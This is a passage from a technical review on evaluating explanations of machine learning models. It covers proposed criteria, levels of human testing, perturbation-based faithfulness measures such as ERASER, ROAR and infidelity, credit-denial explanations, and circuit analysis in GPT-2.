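| Covariate complexity | Can people understand the features and how they interact? | "Late payments" is clearer than "component 17" |
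| Compactness | How long is it? | One sentence or 300 terms |
| Composition | Is the format clear? | A sorted list of points or a dense paragraph |
| Confidence | Does it include a measure of certainty? | How often the bank's predictions are wrong for such applicants |
| Context | Does it suit the user's needs and expertise? | An applicant needs something they can change |
| Coherence | Does it fit what people already believe? | Late payments fit better than postcodes |
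| Controllability | Can the user correct or question it? | The applicant can try out other figures |

Correctness corresponds to faithfulness and coherence to plausibility. Completeness is narrower here than in Gilpin and colleagues' work, because correctness already covers whether the description is true. Nauta and colleagues also separate completeness about outputs from completeness about reasoning. A simple model that always reproduced the bank's decisions would be complete about outputs even if it reached them in a different way.

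Nobody can maximize all twelve properties at once. Adding the postcode makes an explanation more complete but less coherent, and the full formula of a larger model would be less compact. Nauta and colleagues recommend measuring several properties and keeping the results separate. This avoids a misleading total, but it does not settle which explanation to give. An applicant who hopes to reapply next year needs the figure of 48, a lawyer looking for discrimination needs the postcode, and an auditor needs the formula.

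### The dispute over which criterion comes first

Two position papers from May 2026 set different priorities. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge explanations by the decisions they enable. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations should meet the standards of a scientific claim. Neither paper cites the other, and Isabelle Lee and Fazl Barez co-wrote both, so the disagreement is mostly one of emphasis, though each argument implies a reply to the other.

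Orgad and colleagues call research actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions toward a goal outside interpretability. An action is a decision that people would not otherwise have made. They grade research by how concretely it specifies the action and how well it has been validated. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" ranks low on both.

They mainly complain that researchers compare interpretability methods only with one another, so a method can win the comparison and still be worse than a simple alternative. They cite the AxBench benchmark, on which better prompts or a little more training often changed a language model's behaviour more effectively than interpretability methods did. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found the work insufficiently actionable.

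They also report successes. Agia and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how each training example affected a model, to find demonstrations that were harming a robot's learning. The team achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program stronger than any human player, and taught them to grandmasters.

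Lee and colleagues start from a different worry, that researchers will act on wrong explanations. They require a claim about a model to be falsifiable, meaning that a test could disprove it. It must also be reproducible, so that repeated runs and slightly different inputs lead to the same mechanism. Finally, it must be predictive, meaning that it specifies what will happen under new conditions.

They illustrate this with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender, and the model chooses the masculine "el doctor". Suppose researchers find a neuron that causes this choice. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron might detect either doctors or men. Only the first would suggest that the model infers gender from profession. Both explanations fit data like this every time, so reproducibility can't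 show which is right. But they make different predictions about a sentence that describes a woman as a doctor, and an engineer needs to know which is right before changing the model.

Lee and colleagues then judge four families of methods. Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of joint damage in an X-ray, and derive the final answer from those concepts. Probing trains a small classifier to recover a property, such as the gender of a noun, from a network's activations.

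| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. For sparse autoencoders, Lee and colleagues cite a feature associated with refusing requests. Researchers had found it in activations from chat-formatted text, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. The verdicts are broad judgments. Lee and colleagues give no scoring rule, and they barely discuss probing outside the table.

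The translation example implies an objection to judging explanations by their usefulness. An engineer who thinks the neuron detects doctors might alter it and remove the bias on familiar sentences but not on others. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlights strengthen the objection, because they help users despite being entirely false about the model.

Orgad and colleagues can reply that their standard excludes most lucky successes. They also want evidence that changing the component named in an explanation has the predicted effect, that the effect generalizes to other settings, and that unrelated behaviour stays intact. They regard practical use as an additional test, since a finding that works in a realistic setting is less likely to be an artefact of the analysis. A claim could meet all of Lee and colleagues' standards without changing anyone's decision. Lee and colleagues concede that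 falsifiability and reproducibility are not enough for action, and they expect predictivity to provide what is missing. But correctly predicting the effect of a change does not show that the change is better than rewriting the prompt, a comparison that only Orgad and colleagues ask for.

If an explanation is meant to expose gaps in the formalization, as Doshi-Velez and Kim propose, then rigour has to come first. Such an explanation must hold in cases that nobody thought to test, which a record of good decisions does not cover. Usefulness still needs its own evidence, because a true explanation may be unreadable or may leave out what matters to the user. David Bau objects to requiring usefulness early, arguing that researchers cannot know in advance which techniques will become useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and ask the field to track actionability without demanding it of every project.

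### Three levels of testing

The same criterion can be tested in different ways. "Easy to understand" might mean that a loan officer can follow the explanation at work, that a volunteer on the internet can follow it, or that it scores well on some formula. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore distinguish three levels of testing.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users on the real task. For the bank, this might mean asking lawyers to look for discriminatory refusals with and without the explanations. Researchers measure the result of the task, such as how many errors the users find, whether they discover new facts or whether they discriminate less. Researchers may use a shorter or partial version of the task to save time and recruit experts more easily. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a comparison with explanations written by people, since a colleague's note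 might help just as much. This level requires the most expert time and the most careful design. It suits research with a specific application in mind, and success is strong evidence because the experiment measures the actual goal.

Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one, usually with people who are not experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations or predict a model's output. Researchers can recruit more people for less money and control conditions that vary in real work. The method suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. Ideally, the result depends only on the quality of the explanation, regardless of whether the model's prediction was correct. It is difficult to know what the essence of a task is, and Doshi-Velez and Kim list this as an open problem.

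Functionally grounded evaluation replaces people with a formal measure, such as the number of rules in a list or the change in output after deleting part of the input. It requires little besides computing time. Nauta and colleagues note that small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could examine. They also report complaints about user studies, including poor pay for participants recruited online and results that other researchers can rarely replicate.

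### Why formal measures need people first

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider these proxy measures most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or the quantity being measured. A researcher who develops a more accurate decision tree can report its accuracy and call the tree interpretable, provided that someone has already shown that people understand such trees. Similarly, shorter explanations count as an improvement only if someone has shown that shortness helps.

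Suppose people understand a list of 8 rules as well as a list of 4, but cannot follow a list of 20. Cutting a list from 20 rules to 8 would then make it easier to understand, while cutting it from 8 to 4 would not, and might make it less accurate. Both cuts lower the rule count, so only an experiment with people could show which one helps.

The condition follows from the argument from incompleteness. Nobody can fully write down what makes a model understandable to a loan officer, so a rule count is also incomplete. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that once researchers have chosen a measure, the rest is an optimization problem. A computer will exploit whatever the measure leaves out. It might shorten a list of rules by merging income, debts and late payments into a single index that no loan officer understands. The rule count would improve even though the list was harder to understand, just as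 the pneumonia models scored well on the records while associating asthma with low risk.

Doshi-Velez and Kim allow two exceptions, for methods that are not yet mature and for cases in which experiments on people would be unethical. Nauta and colleagues cite a warning from Greenberg and Buxton, who study how people use computers, that testing a design on users too soon can lead designers to abandon promising ideas. But Doshi-Velez and Kim do not specify when a method becomes mature, so researchers could rely on the first exception indefinitely.

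The condition is compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that human judgment should play no part in testing faithfulness, because the two requirements apply to different measures. Shortness is valuable only because people have to read the explanation, so experiments with people must justify using it as a measure. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model, and researchers can check a measure of it on models whose workings they already know. To conclude that a faithful explanation will help someone, a researcher still has to test it with people. But user studies can favour the wrong method, because people tend to prefer simple explanations, a bias Herman warned about. Ancona and colleagues, whom Nauta and colleagues cite, argue that this penalizes methods that describe the network better.

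### Matching the test to the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim's general rule is that the test should match the claim. If a researcher claims that a method helps lawyers find discriminatory refusals, the evidence should come from that application, or at least from an experiment with people on a closely related task. If the claim is only that a new algorithm finds shorter rule lists of equal accuracy, counting rules and errors is enough. A claim that the method makes decisions fairer would need more evidence than the length of its rule lists.

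Even a well-designed experiment covers only one method and one task. To generalize, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large table in which each row is a real task and each column is a method, and each cell records how well people performed that task with that method. One cell might show how much a decision tree of depth less than 4 helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States. A computer could then look for a few hidden factors that account for the results, much as a film service predicts ratings from those of other viewers. It assigns a short list of numbers u to each task and v to each method so that

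performance ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …

In an invented example, a decision at a patient's bedside has u = (0.9, 0.1) and a long scientific analysis has u = (0.1, 0.9). A short rule list has v = (0.8, 0.2) and a detailed set of curves has v = (0.3, 0.9). The predicted performance at the bedside is 0.74 with the rules and 0.36 with the curves. For the scientific analysis, it is 0.26 with the rules and 0.84 with the curves. The calculation does not determine what the two numbers in each pair mean. Researchers would have to propose a meaning, perhaps speed and detail, and test it.

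Doshi-Velez and Kim did not fill in the table, and they acknowledge that doing so would be expensive. Filling every cell for twenty tasks and twenty methods would take 400 experiments. They suggest shared collections of problems, linked to experts willing to do paid assessments. One collection might contain clinical cases in which the doctor has information missing from the computer's records, and another, loan decisions for lawyers to examine. A new task would also start with an empty row, so the calculation could not place it until researchers had run some experiments or described it in terms of known factors.

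They therefore suggest factors that might matter, as hypotheses to test in cheaper experiments. Tasks may differ in whether the user needs a global or a local explanation, how much time is available, and what the user already knows. Preventing a medical error at the bedside and removing abusive posts from social media may call for similar explanations, because both require a quick decision about a single case. The location and severity of the incompleteness may matter too. One person may want to check a self-driving car against a fixed list of dangerous situations, while another may want general assurance that it drives safely in cities.

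Methods may differ in their cognitive chunks, the basic units of an explanation. A chunk could be a raw input, a meaningful group of inputs or a typical example. The bank might list 24 monthly payments separately or combine them into one chunk called "payment record". Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how many chunks people can handle, whether defining new chunks from simpler ones helps, and whether some ways of combining chunks are more natural than others. They also ask how well people understand chunks that involve uncertainty. The answers probably depend on expertise. A clinician already groups autism and ADHD as developmental conditions, and may prefer a larger model that confirms known facts to a smaller, more obscure one.

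### How researchers test explanations in practice

Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. Another 58% included a quantitative test. Only 22% included a study with people, and 23% of those studies used domain experts, which is roughly 16 papers, or about 5% of the total. Nauta and colleagues count studies with domain experts as application-grounded evaluation.

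Quantitative testing became somewhat more common over the period, but the share of papers with user studies stayed around 20%. Most papers that tested explanations quantitatively measured only one or two of the twelve properties. Even papers with quantitative tests often measured coherence, which is whether an explanation matches people's expectations. It was one of the two properties they measured most often, ahead of correctness.

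Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database and searched the titles and abstracts for signs of testing with people. This left 253 papers, of which 128 reported a human study. That is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

The difference from Nauta and colleagues' 22% does not show a decline, because Nauta and colleagues read the main text of each paper, while Suh and colleagues read only those whose title or abstract passed a keyword search. The search required a word such as "user" or "human" followed closely by one such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 40 doctors" would have been missed. The true share is therefore probably well above 0.7%. Suh and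 colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise it only to 7%. They also accept that some scientific papers may not need a user study, because experts can check the discovered principles directly.

They read the papers that passed the search and found that, of the 237 relevant ones, 109 had no human evaluation despite using language that suggested one. Some researchers argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no test, and others compared their method's output with human labels. Of the 128 papers that did test with people, 13 didn't report how many participants they had. Many relied on students, although the intended users were pilots, doctors or security experts, and several had only two or three experts. Some researchers only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared its explanations with obviously worse ones that contained grammatical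 or logical errors.

Neither survey shows how often researchers meet Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition for formal measures. Finding out would require tracing each measure back to an earlier experiment with people, but both surveys counted only the tests that each paper itself reported.

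## Testing explanations of single predictions by changing the input

If an explanation names the words that led a model to call a review negative, researchers can delete those words and run the model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for rationales, report that most automatic tests of faithfulness work this way. The tester alters the input based on an attribution or a rationale and compares the model's scores before and after. This meets Jacovi and Goldberg's requirement that the result not depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. But the tester still has to choose what to alter, what to put in its place and which response counts as success, and these choices can determine which of two explanations scores better.

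### How redundancy reverses a ranking

Consider a small invented model that estimates the probability that a hotel review is negative:

s = 0.1 + 0.6 × max(x₁, x₂) + 0.2 × x₃

Here x₁ is 1 if the review contains "awful" and 0 if it does not, and x₂ and x₃ do the same for "filthy" and "noisy". The model adds 0.6 if the review contains "awful" or "filthy", and no more than that if it contains both. For a review with all three words, s = 0.9.

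DeYoung and colleagues score a rationale R with two measures:

sufficiency = s(whole input) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(whole input) − s(input without R)

Sufficiency is the loss when the model receives nothing but the rationale, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness is the loss when the tester deletes the rationale, so a high value is good. For two one-word rationales, the results are:

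| Rationale | Score with the rationale alone | Sufficiency | Score without the rationale | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "awful" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "noisy" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

"Awful" is the better rationale by sufficiency because it supports most of the score by itself. But deleting it changes nothing, because "filthy" is still there. "Noisy" is the better rationale by comprehensiveness because deleting it removes a small contribution that no other word can replace. Both results are correct, since sufficiency measures what a word supports by itself and comprehensiveness measures what is lost without it. Highlighting a word doesn't show which of the two is meant.

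The two measures can also disagree about longer rationales. "Awful" and "filthy" together have a sufficiency of 0.2 and a comprehensiveness of 0.6, while "awful" and "noisy" have 0 and 0.2, so the second pair is better on sufficiency and the first on comprehensiveness. Quoting the whole review would give the best possible value on both measures but would explain nothing, so testers have to control the length of the rationale. For attributions, DeYoung and colleagues do this by computing both measures for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaging the results.

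They compared three kinds of attribution on seven collections of text: attention weights, LIME, and gradients, which measure how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in each word's numerical representation. On five of the seven, gradients scored better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency, although the differences in sufficiency were at most 0.015. LIME was best on both measures in six of the seven, so the measures can agree when one method scores much better than the others. LIME may have an advantage because it computes its weights from the model's outputs on altered inputs, which is similar to what the test does. On five of the seven collections, attention weights were the closest match to the passages that people had marked, even though their comprehensiveness was always lower than that of gradients.

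### Deletion and insertion curves

A saliency map ranks every pixel in an image, so a tester can change pixels in order of rank instead of choosing a cut-off. *RISE* (Petsiuk et al., 2018) introduced two widely used tests that do this. In the deletion test, a program sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero, records the model's score, and repeats this with the next group until the image is blank. It then calculates the area under the curve of scores. A good ranking makes the score fall early, so a smaller area is better. In the insertion test, the program starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) adapts both tests to systems that locate objects in a picture.

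The hotel review has only three features, so its curves have three steps. The table gives the areas for three rankings, with the width of the curve set to 1:

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful, filthy, noisy | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.63 |
| awful, noisy, filthy | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 |
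| noisy, awful, filthy | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.57 |

The ranking "awful, noisy, filthy" is the best of the three by insertion and the worst by deletion. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) shows that if both tests use the same blank background, inserting the most important features first gives the same scores, in reverse order, as deleting the least important first. Deletion therefore measures how quickly the score falls as the top-ranked features are removed, while insertion measures how long it stays high as the bottom-ranked features are removed.

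On real images, *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps do better on deletion, while more spread-out maps do better on insertion because they restore useful secondary details. The paper recommends deletion because its early steps stay close to the original photograph, while insertion starts from a black image. But a full deletion curve also ends at a black image, so this advantage applies to only part of the test.

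### Testing the numbers in an attribution

Curves and rationales use only the order of the features. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test the numbers themselves:

infidelity = E[(I · φ − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

In this formula, φ is the list of attributions and I is a change that the tester subtracts from the input x. The product I · φ multiplies each entry of I by its attribution and adds up the results to give the drop in score that the attributions predict. The actual drop is s(x) − s(x − I). E is the average over the changes the tester chose to try. Lower infidelity is better.

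Infidelity can rank the same two attributions in opposite orders, depending on which words the tester deletes. Deleting a word from the hotel review subtracts 1 from its feature. Suppose one attribution gives the three words 0, 0 and 0.2, and a second, which follows SHAP's rule with an empty review as the baseline, gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. If the tester deletes one word at a time, the score drops by 0, 0 and 0.2. The first attribution then has an infidelity of 0, and the SHAP attribution has (0.09 + 0.09 + 0) / 3 = 0.06. If the tester deletes all three words at once, the score drops by 0.8. The SHAP values add up to 0.8, so their infidelity is 0, while the first attribution's values add up to 0.2, so its infidelity is (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36.

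Yeh and colleagues prove that this holds generally. The gradient has the lowest infidelity when the changes to single features are very small. When single features are deleted, the best explanation is the list of drops in the model's output that each deletion causes. When groups of features are deleted in a particular mixture, it is the Shapley values on which SHAP relies. The tester's choice of changes therefore determines which method scores best. Infidelity is useful for checking an attribution against a stated question, but not for deciding which question matters.

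Yeh and colleagues also measure sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. A method that gives the same explanation for every input would score best on sensitivity alone, so they recommend lowering sensitivity only when doing so doesn't raise infidelity. They found that averaging a method's explanations over slightly different inputs often lowered both.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

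A photograph with most of its pixels missing is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. If the score falls, the missing pixels may have been important, or the model may respond badly to strange pictures. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a network that classified 76.68% of intact test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for classification, and unfamiliarity had caused most of the drop in accuracy.

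Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They computed an attribution for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall in accuracy means a better attribution. They checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. The worst ranking puts the 12 useless features first. Removing features in that order quickly lowered accuracy when the model was not retrained, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining accuracy stayed level until all 12 had been removed.

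Hooker and colleagues then created 540 altered datasets from three image collections and trained five networks on each. Three popular methods did no better than removing random pixels or using an edge detector that ignores the model. The first uses plain gradients. The second, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The third, guided backpropagation, traces the output back to the pixels but discards negative signals. Two variants that used the squares or the variance of gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image did far better. Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, but nearly all methods then scored about the same.

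### Objections to retraining

ROAR solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs by replacing the model with retrained networks. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR then mainly measures how well a method finds the important features of the dataset, because the attribution explains the original model rather than the retrained ones. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original model.

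The result is harder to interpret when accuracy doesn't fall. Suppose an engineer deletes "awful" from every hotel review and retrains the model. If "filthy" usually appears in the same reviews, the new model can use that word instead and lose almost no accuracy, even if the original model used only "awful". Hooker and colleagues recognized this limitation and recommended removing features in several steps, so that a sudden drop in accuracy would show when the last of a group of redundant features had been removed.

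Another fault of ROAR is that smoothing a map tends to improve its score. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that two methods with smooth maps did slightly better on ROAR than its own method. Smoothing its own maps closed the gap. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this systematically by blurring the maps of existing methods without using the image, the label or the model. Blurring lowered retrained accuracy further, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another kind of smoothing improved the result in 74.

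Blurring a map cannot add information about the model, but it may average away noise so that the highest-ranked pixels better reflect the information already there. Part of the improvement could therefore be legitimate. But Song and colleagues also show that the shape of the removed area affects accuracy even when the pixels are removed at random. On photographs of bird species, networks retrained after a random half of the pixels had been removed were 71% accurate. When the missing half was a single randomly placed rectangle, accuracy was 28%. Much of the picture can be recovered from the pixels around scattered gaps, whereas a rectangle may cover the whole bird.

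They add an invented case to show how severe the problem can be. A label is the result of the first of two coin tosses, and an attribution names whichever toss a given model relies on. Removing the named toss removes the information about the label only when the attribution names the first toss. If every attribution is replaced with one that always names the first toss, the test removes that information every time and the ROAR score is perfect, but the attribution is the same for every model and explains none of them. Like a count of rules, ROAR leaves out something essential, in this case whether the attribution depends on the model.

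In 2022, Rong and colleagues designed a variant called ROAD to prevent the shape of the removed area from giving away the label. Song and colleagues found that blurring also improved ROAD scores, in 78 of 81 comparisons. They ask researchers to report how smooth the maps are alongside the scores, not to abandon either test. They tested only images, so the size of the effect in text is an open question.

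### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a direct test of whether a saliency map depends on the model. A network's weights encode what it learned in training, so an explanation that helps engineers find faults in the network should change when the weights do. The paper illustrates this with the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the explanation is the gradient, (w₁, w₂). If the weights change from (3, 1) to (−2, 5), so does the explanation.

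The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the saliency maps from before and after. They randomized the whole network, each layer on its own, and progressively more layers. They also compared a normally trained network with one trained on shuffled labels, which leave nothing meaningful to learn about the pictures. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that guided backpropagation and a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps were largely unaffected by the weights and the training data. Someone looking for a fault in the network would therefore learn mostly about the picture from such a map.

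The result made randomization a standard check, but two papers from 2021 qualified it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified responded to randomization, and that the outcome depends on how the researcher randomizes the weights. Random weights can make the network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a map may change because of the noise.

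*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome also depends on the pictures. In a photograph of one object on a plain background, a map that outlines the object may be right for the trained network. A random network also responds to strong edges, so its map may look similar. The researchers therefore made pictures of two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Each network's maps highlighted the object it had learned to name and looked different from a random network's maps. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the check.

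The revised check is stronger evidence because the researchers know which object determines the label. It only partly restores confidence in guided backpropagation, which also did no better than random removal in ROAR. Passing either check does not establish that a map is faithful. The randomization test can expose a method that ignores the model, but a program that converted the weights into a unique but meaningless pattern would pass it.

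### Unreliable measures and impossible inferences

The tests also disagree with one another. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues assessed measures for saliency maps with the kind of reliability tests psychologists use on questionnaires, which check whether items agree with one another and give stable results. They found that the measures do not capture the same notion of fidelity, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for language models, found no consensus on how to measure interpretability. Different measures had already led to conflicting conclusions about attention weights. Shanklin and colleagues also quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concluded that some fidelity measures "are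 not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for flexible classes of models such as neural networks, attribution methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring certain facts about how the model behaves. This limit applies even when the attributions are computed perfectly. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its score for the baseline, and linear if, roughly, its attributions for a sum of models are the sums of its attributions for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

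Suppose a lender's score depends only on income, and the baseline applicant has an income of 30 (in thousands) and a score of 0. An applicant with an income of 40 scores 10. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 10, the difference between the two scores, regardless of the scores at other incomes. In one model, each additional thousand adds a point, so an income of 41 gives 11. In another, the score rises to 14 at an income of 38 and then falls by 2 points per thousand, so an income of 41 gives 8. The attribution is the same in both models, but a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score only in the first.

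This limits what people can infer from an attribution in general. It does not show that attributions are uninformative about every real model, since many models may be smoother than the lender's. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what the user wants to know and then querying the model directly. For example, the lender's applicant only has to ask for the score at 41.

### Faithfulness as an incomplete requirement

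Shanklin and colleagues offer an explanation for why the measures disagree. They describe each measure by three choices. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model. The assessment specifies what response counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging them. They rebuilt eight measures in this form and proved that each version ranks explanations exactly as the original does:

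| Measure | Comparisons | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution | The score changes by the predicted amount | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features replaced with baseline values | The score falls more for groups with larger total attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | The score falls | Mean (one comparison) |
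| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked image regions replaced with random values, step by step | The score falls | Mean |
| Prediction gap on important features | Random noise added to top-ranked features | The score changes in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The score stays high | Mean (one comparison) |
| Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image | The score is high | Mean |
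| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Random noise added to the other features | The score stays the same | Mean |

They also constructed a model with four features and three attributions for one of its outputs. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution first. Adding features to the input never lowers this model's score, so the disagreement does not depend on the model behaving strangely.

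Such disagreement could arise because people have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, because they make the same idea precise in different ways, or because they measure the same precise quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight measures differ mainly in how they make a shared idea precise. All of them check a claim about the model against the model's scores, but they would give different results even if every calculation were exact.

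More fundamentally, they argue that an explanation can be accurate only if it contains a definite claim, and common forms of explanation do not. A rationale may mean that the prediction depends on the selected words or that those words are enough to produce it. An attribution may be a prediction of how the score will change, a ranking of the features, or just a way of selecting the top few. Faithfulness is therefore an incomplete requirement, and the rest has to come from the explanation's intended use. On this account, the incompleteness that Doshi-Velez and Kim saw in goals such as safety also affects the test of the explanation.

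The argument accounts well for the hotel review, where each measure is correct for a different question. It accounts less well for the faults of ROAR, which Shanklin and colleagues leave outside their framework because it retrains the model. ROAR rewards blurry maps, which nobody who uses it wants, so this is a measurement error whatever the explanation is for. The eight measures also share an idea partly because of how Shanklin and colleagues selected them. Their form allows only measures that use the model's scores, which excludes any view that an explanation must match the internal computation. They accordingly limit their conclusion to tests of attributions and rationales.

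### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their approach to credit denials, for which American law requires faithful explanations. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the Act's implementing regulation requires these reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered". Congress wanted to discourage discrimination, which a lender could conceal behind a false reason, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their finances. But the lender does not have to describe how a factor counted against the applicant, and the rules do not prescribe a single method for selecting the reasons.

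Researchers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, have proposed such a method, and the bank has applied to patent it. The method groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses the Shapley rule to divide the difference between the two scores among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the method selects the same reasons as a version of faithfulness correlation would, so it contains an implicit test of faithfulness. They ask whether its choices suit the purpose of the notice.

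The reference profile is one such choice. The bank's original rule scored applicants as 0.5 × income − 8 × late payments, and the refused applicant had an income of 40 and two late payments. Compared with a strong applicant who has an income of 80 and no late payments, this applicant loses 20 points through income and 16 through late payments, so income is the main reason for the refusal. Compared with someone who just passes, with an income of 36 and one late payment, the applicant gains 2 points through income and loses 8 through late payments, so income is no longer a reason.

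Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the passing score. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and applicants need to know where they fell short. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. The regulation partly supports their view, since one of its example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. But another uses the average of all applicants, so the regulation does not settle which reference to use.

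Factors that act together are harder to rank. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent applications for credit add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley rule splits the 4 equally between the two interacting factors, so a notice limited to two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

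Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one separately would solve this case but fail in another. Suppose the lender adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking assigns the penalty to neither factor, just as deleting "awful" from the hotel review had no effect while "filthy" remained. The Shapley rule would divide the penalty between the factors, and the notice might name both. But the lender need not explain how they combine, so an applicant could correct one, apply again and be refused again.

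## Testing explanations of a network's internal mechanism

A mechanistic explanation names some parts of a network and is meant to show how they work together to produce a behaviour. A lender's notice, by contrast, lists the factors behind a loan refusal without explaining how the model combined them.

Researchers test such a claim by running the network on an input, overwriting the activations of some part, letting the rest of the computation continue and measuring how the output changes. Barez and colleagues call the basic version activation patching. Unlike deleting words from a review, it lets the tester intervene at steps between input and output. The result still depends on the tester's choices, as it does with deleted words.

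### A circuit that chooses between two names

The best-known example is an explanation of how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. It attributed this to 26 attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads detect the repeated name, others direct attention away from it, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers call such a set of cooperating parts a circuit.

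Wang and colleagues measured performance, F, by how far the model's raw score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. For the whole model M, F is 3.56, and the right name has the higher score in 99.3% of sentences. To measure the circuit C by itself, they replaced the output of every other head with an average. They then set three criteria, in which ∖ means "without":

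- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
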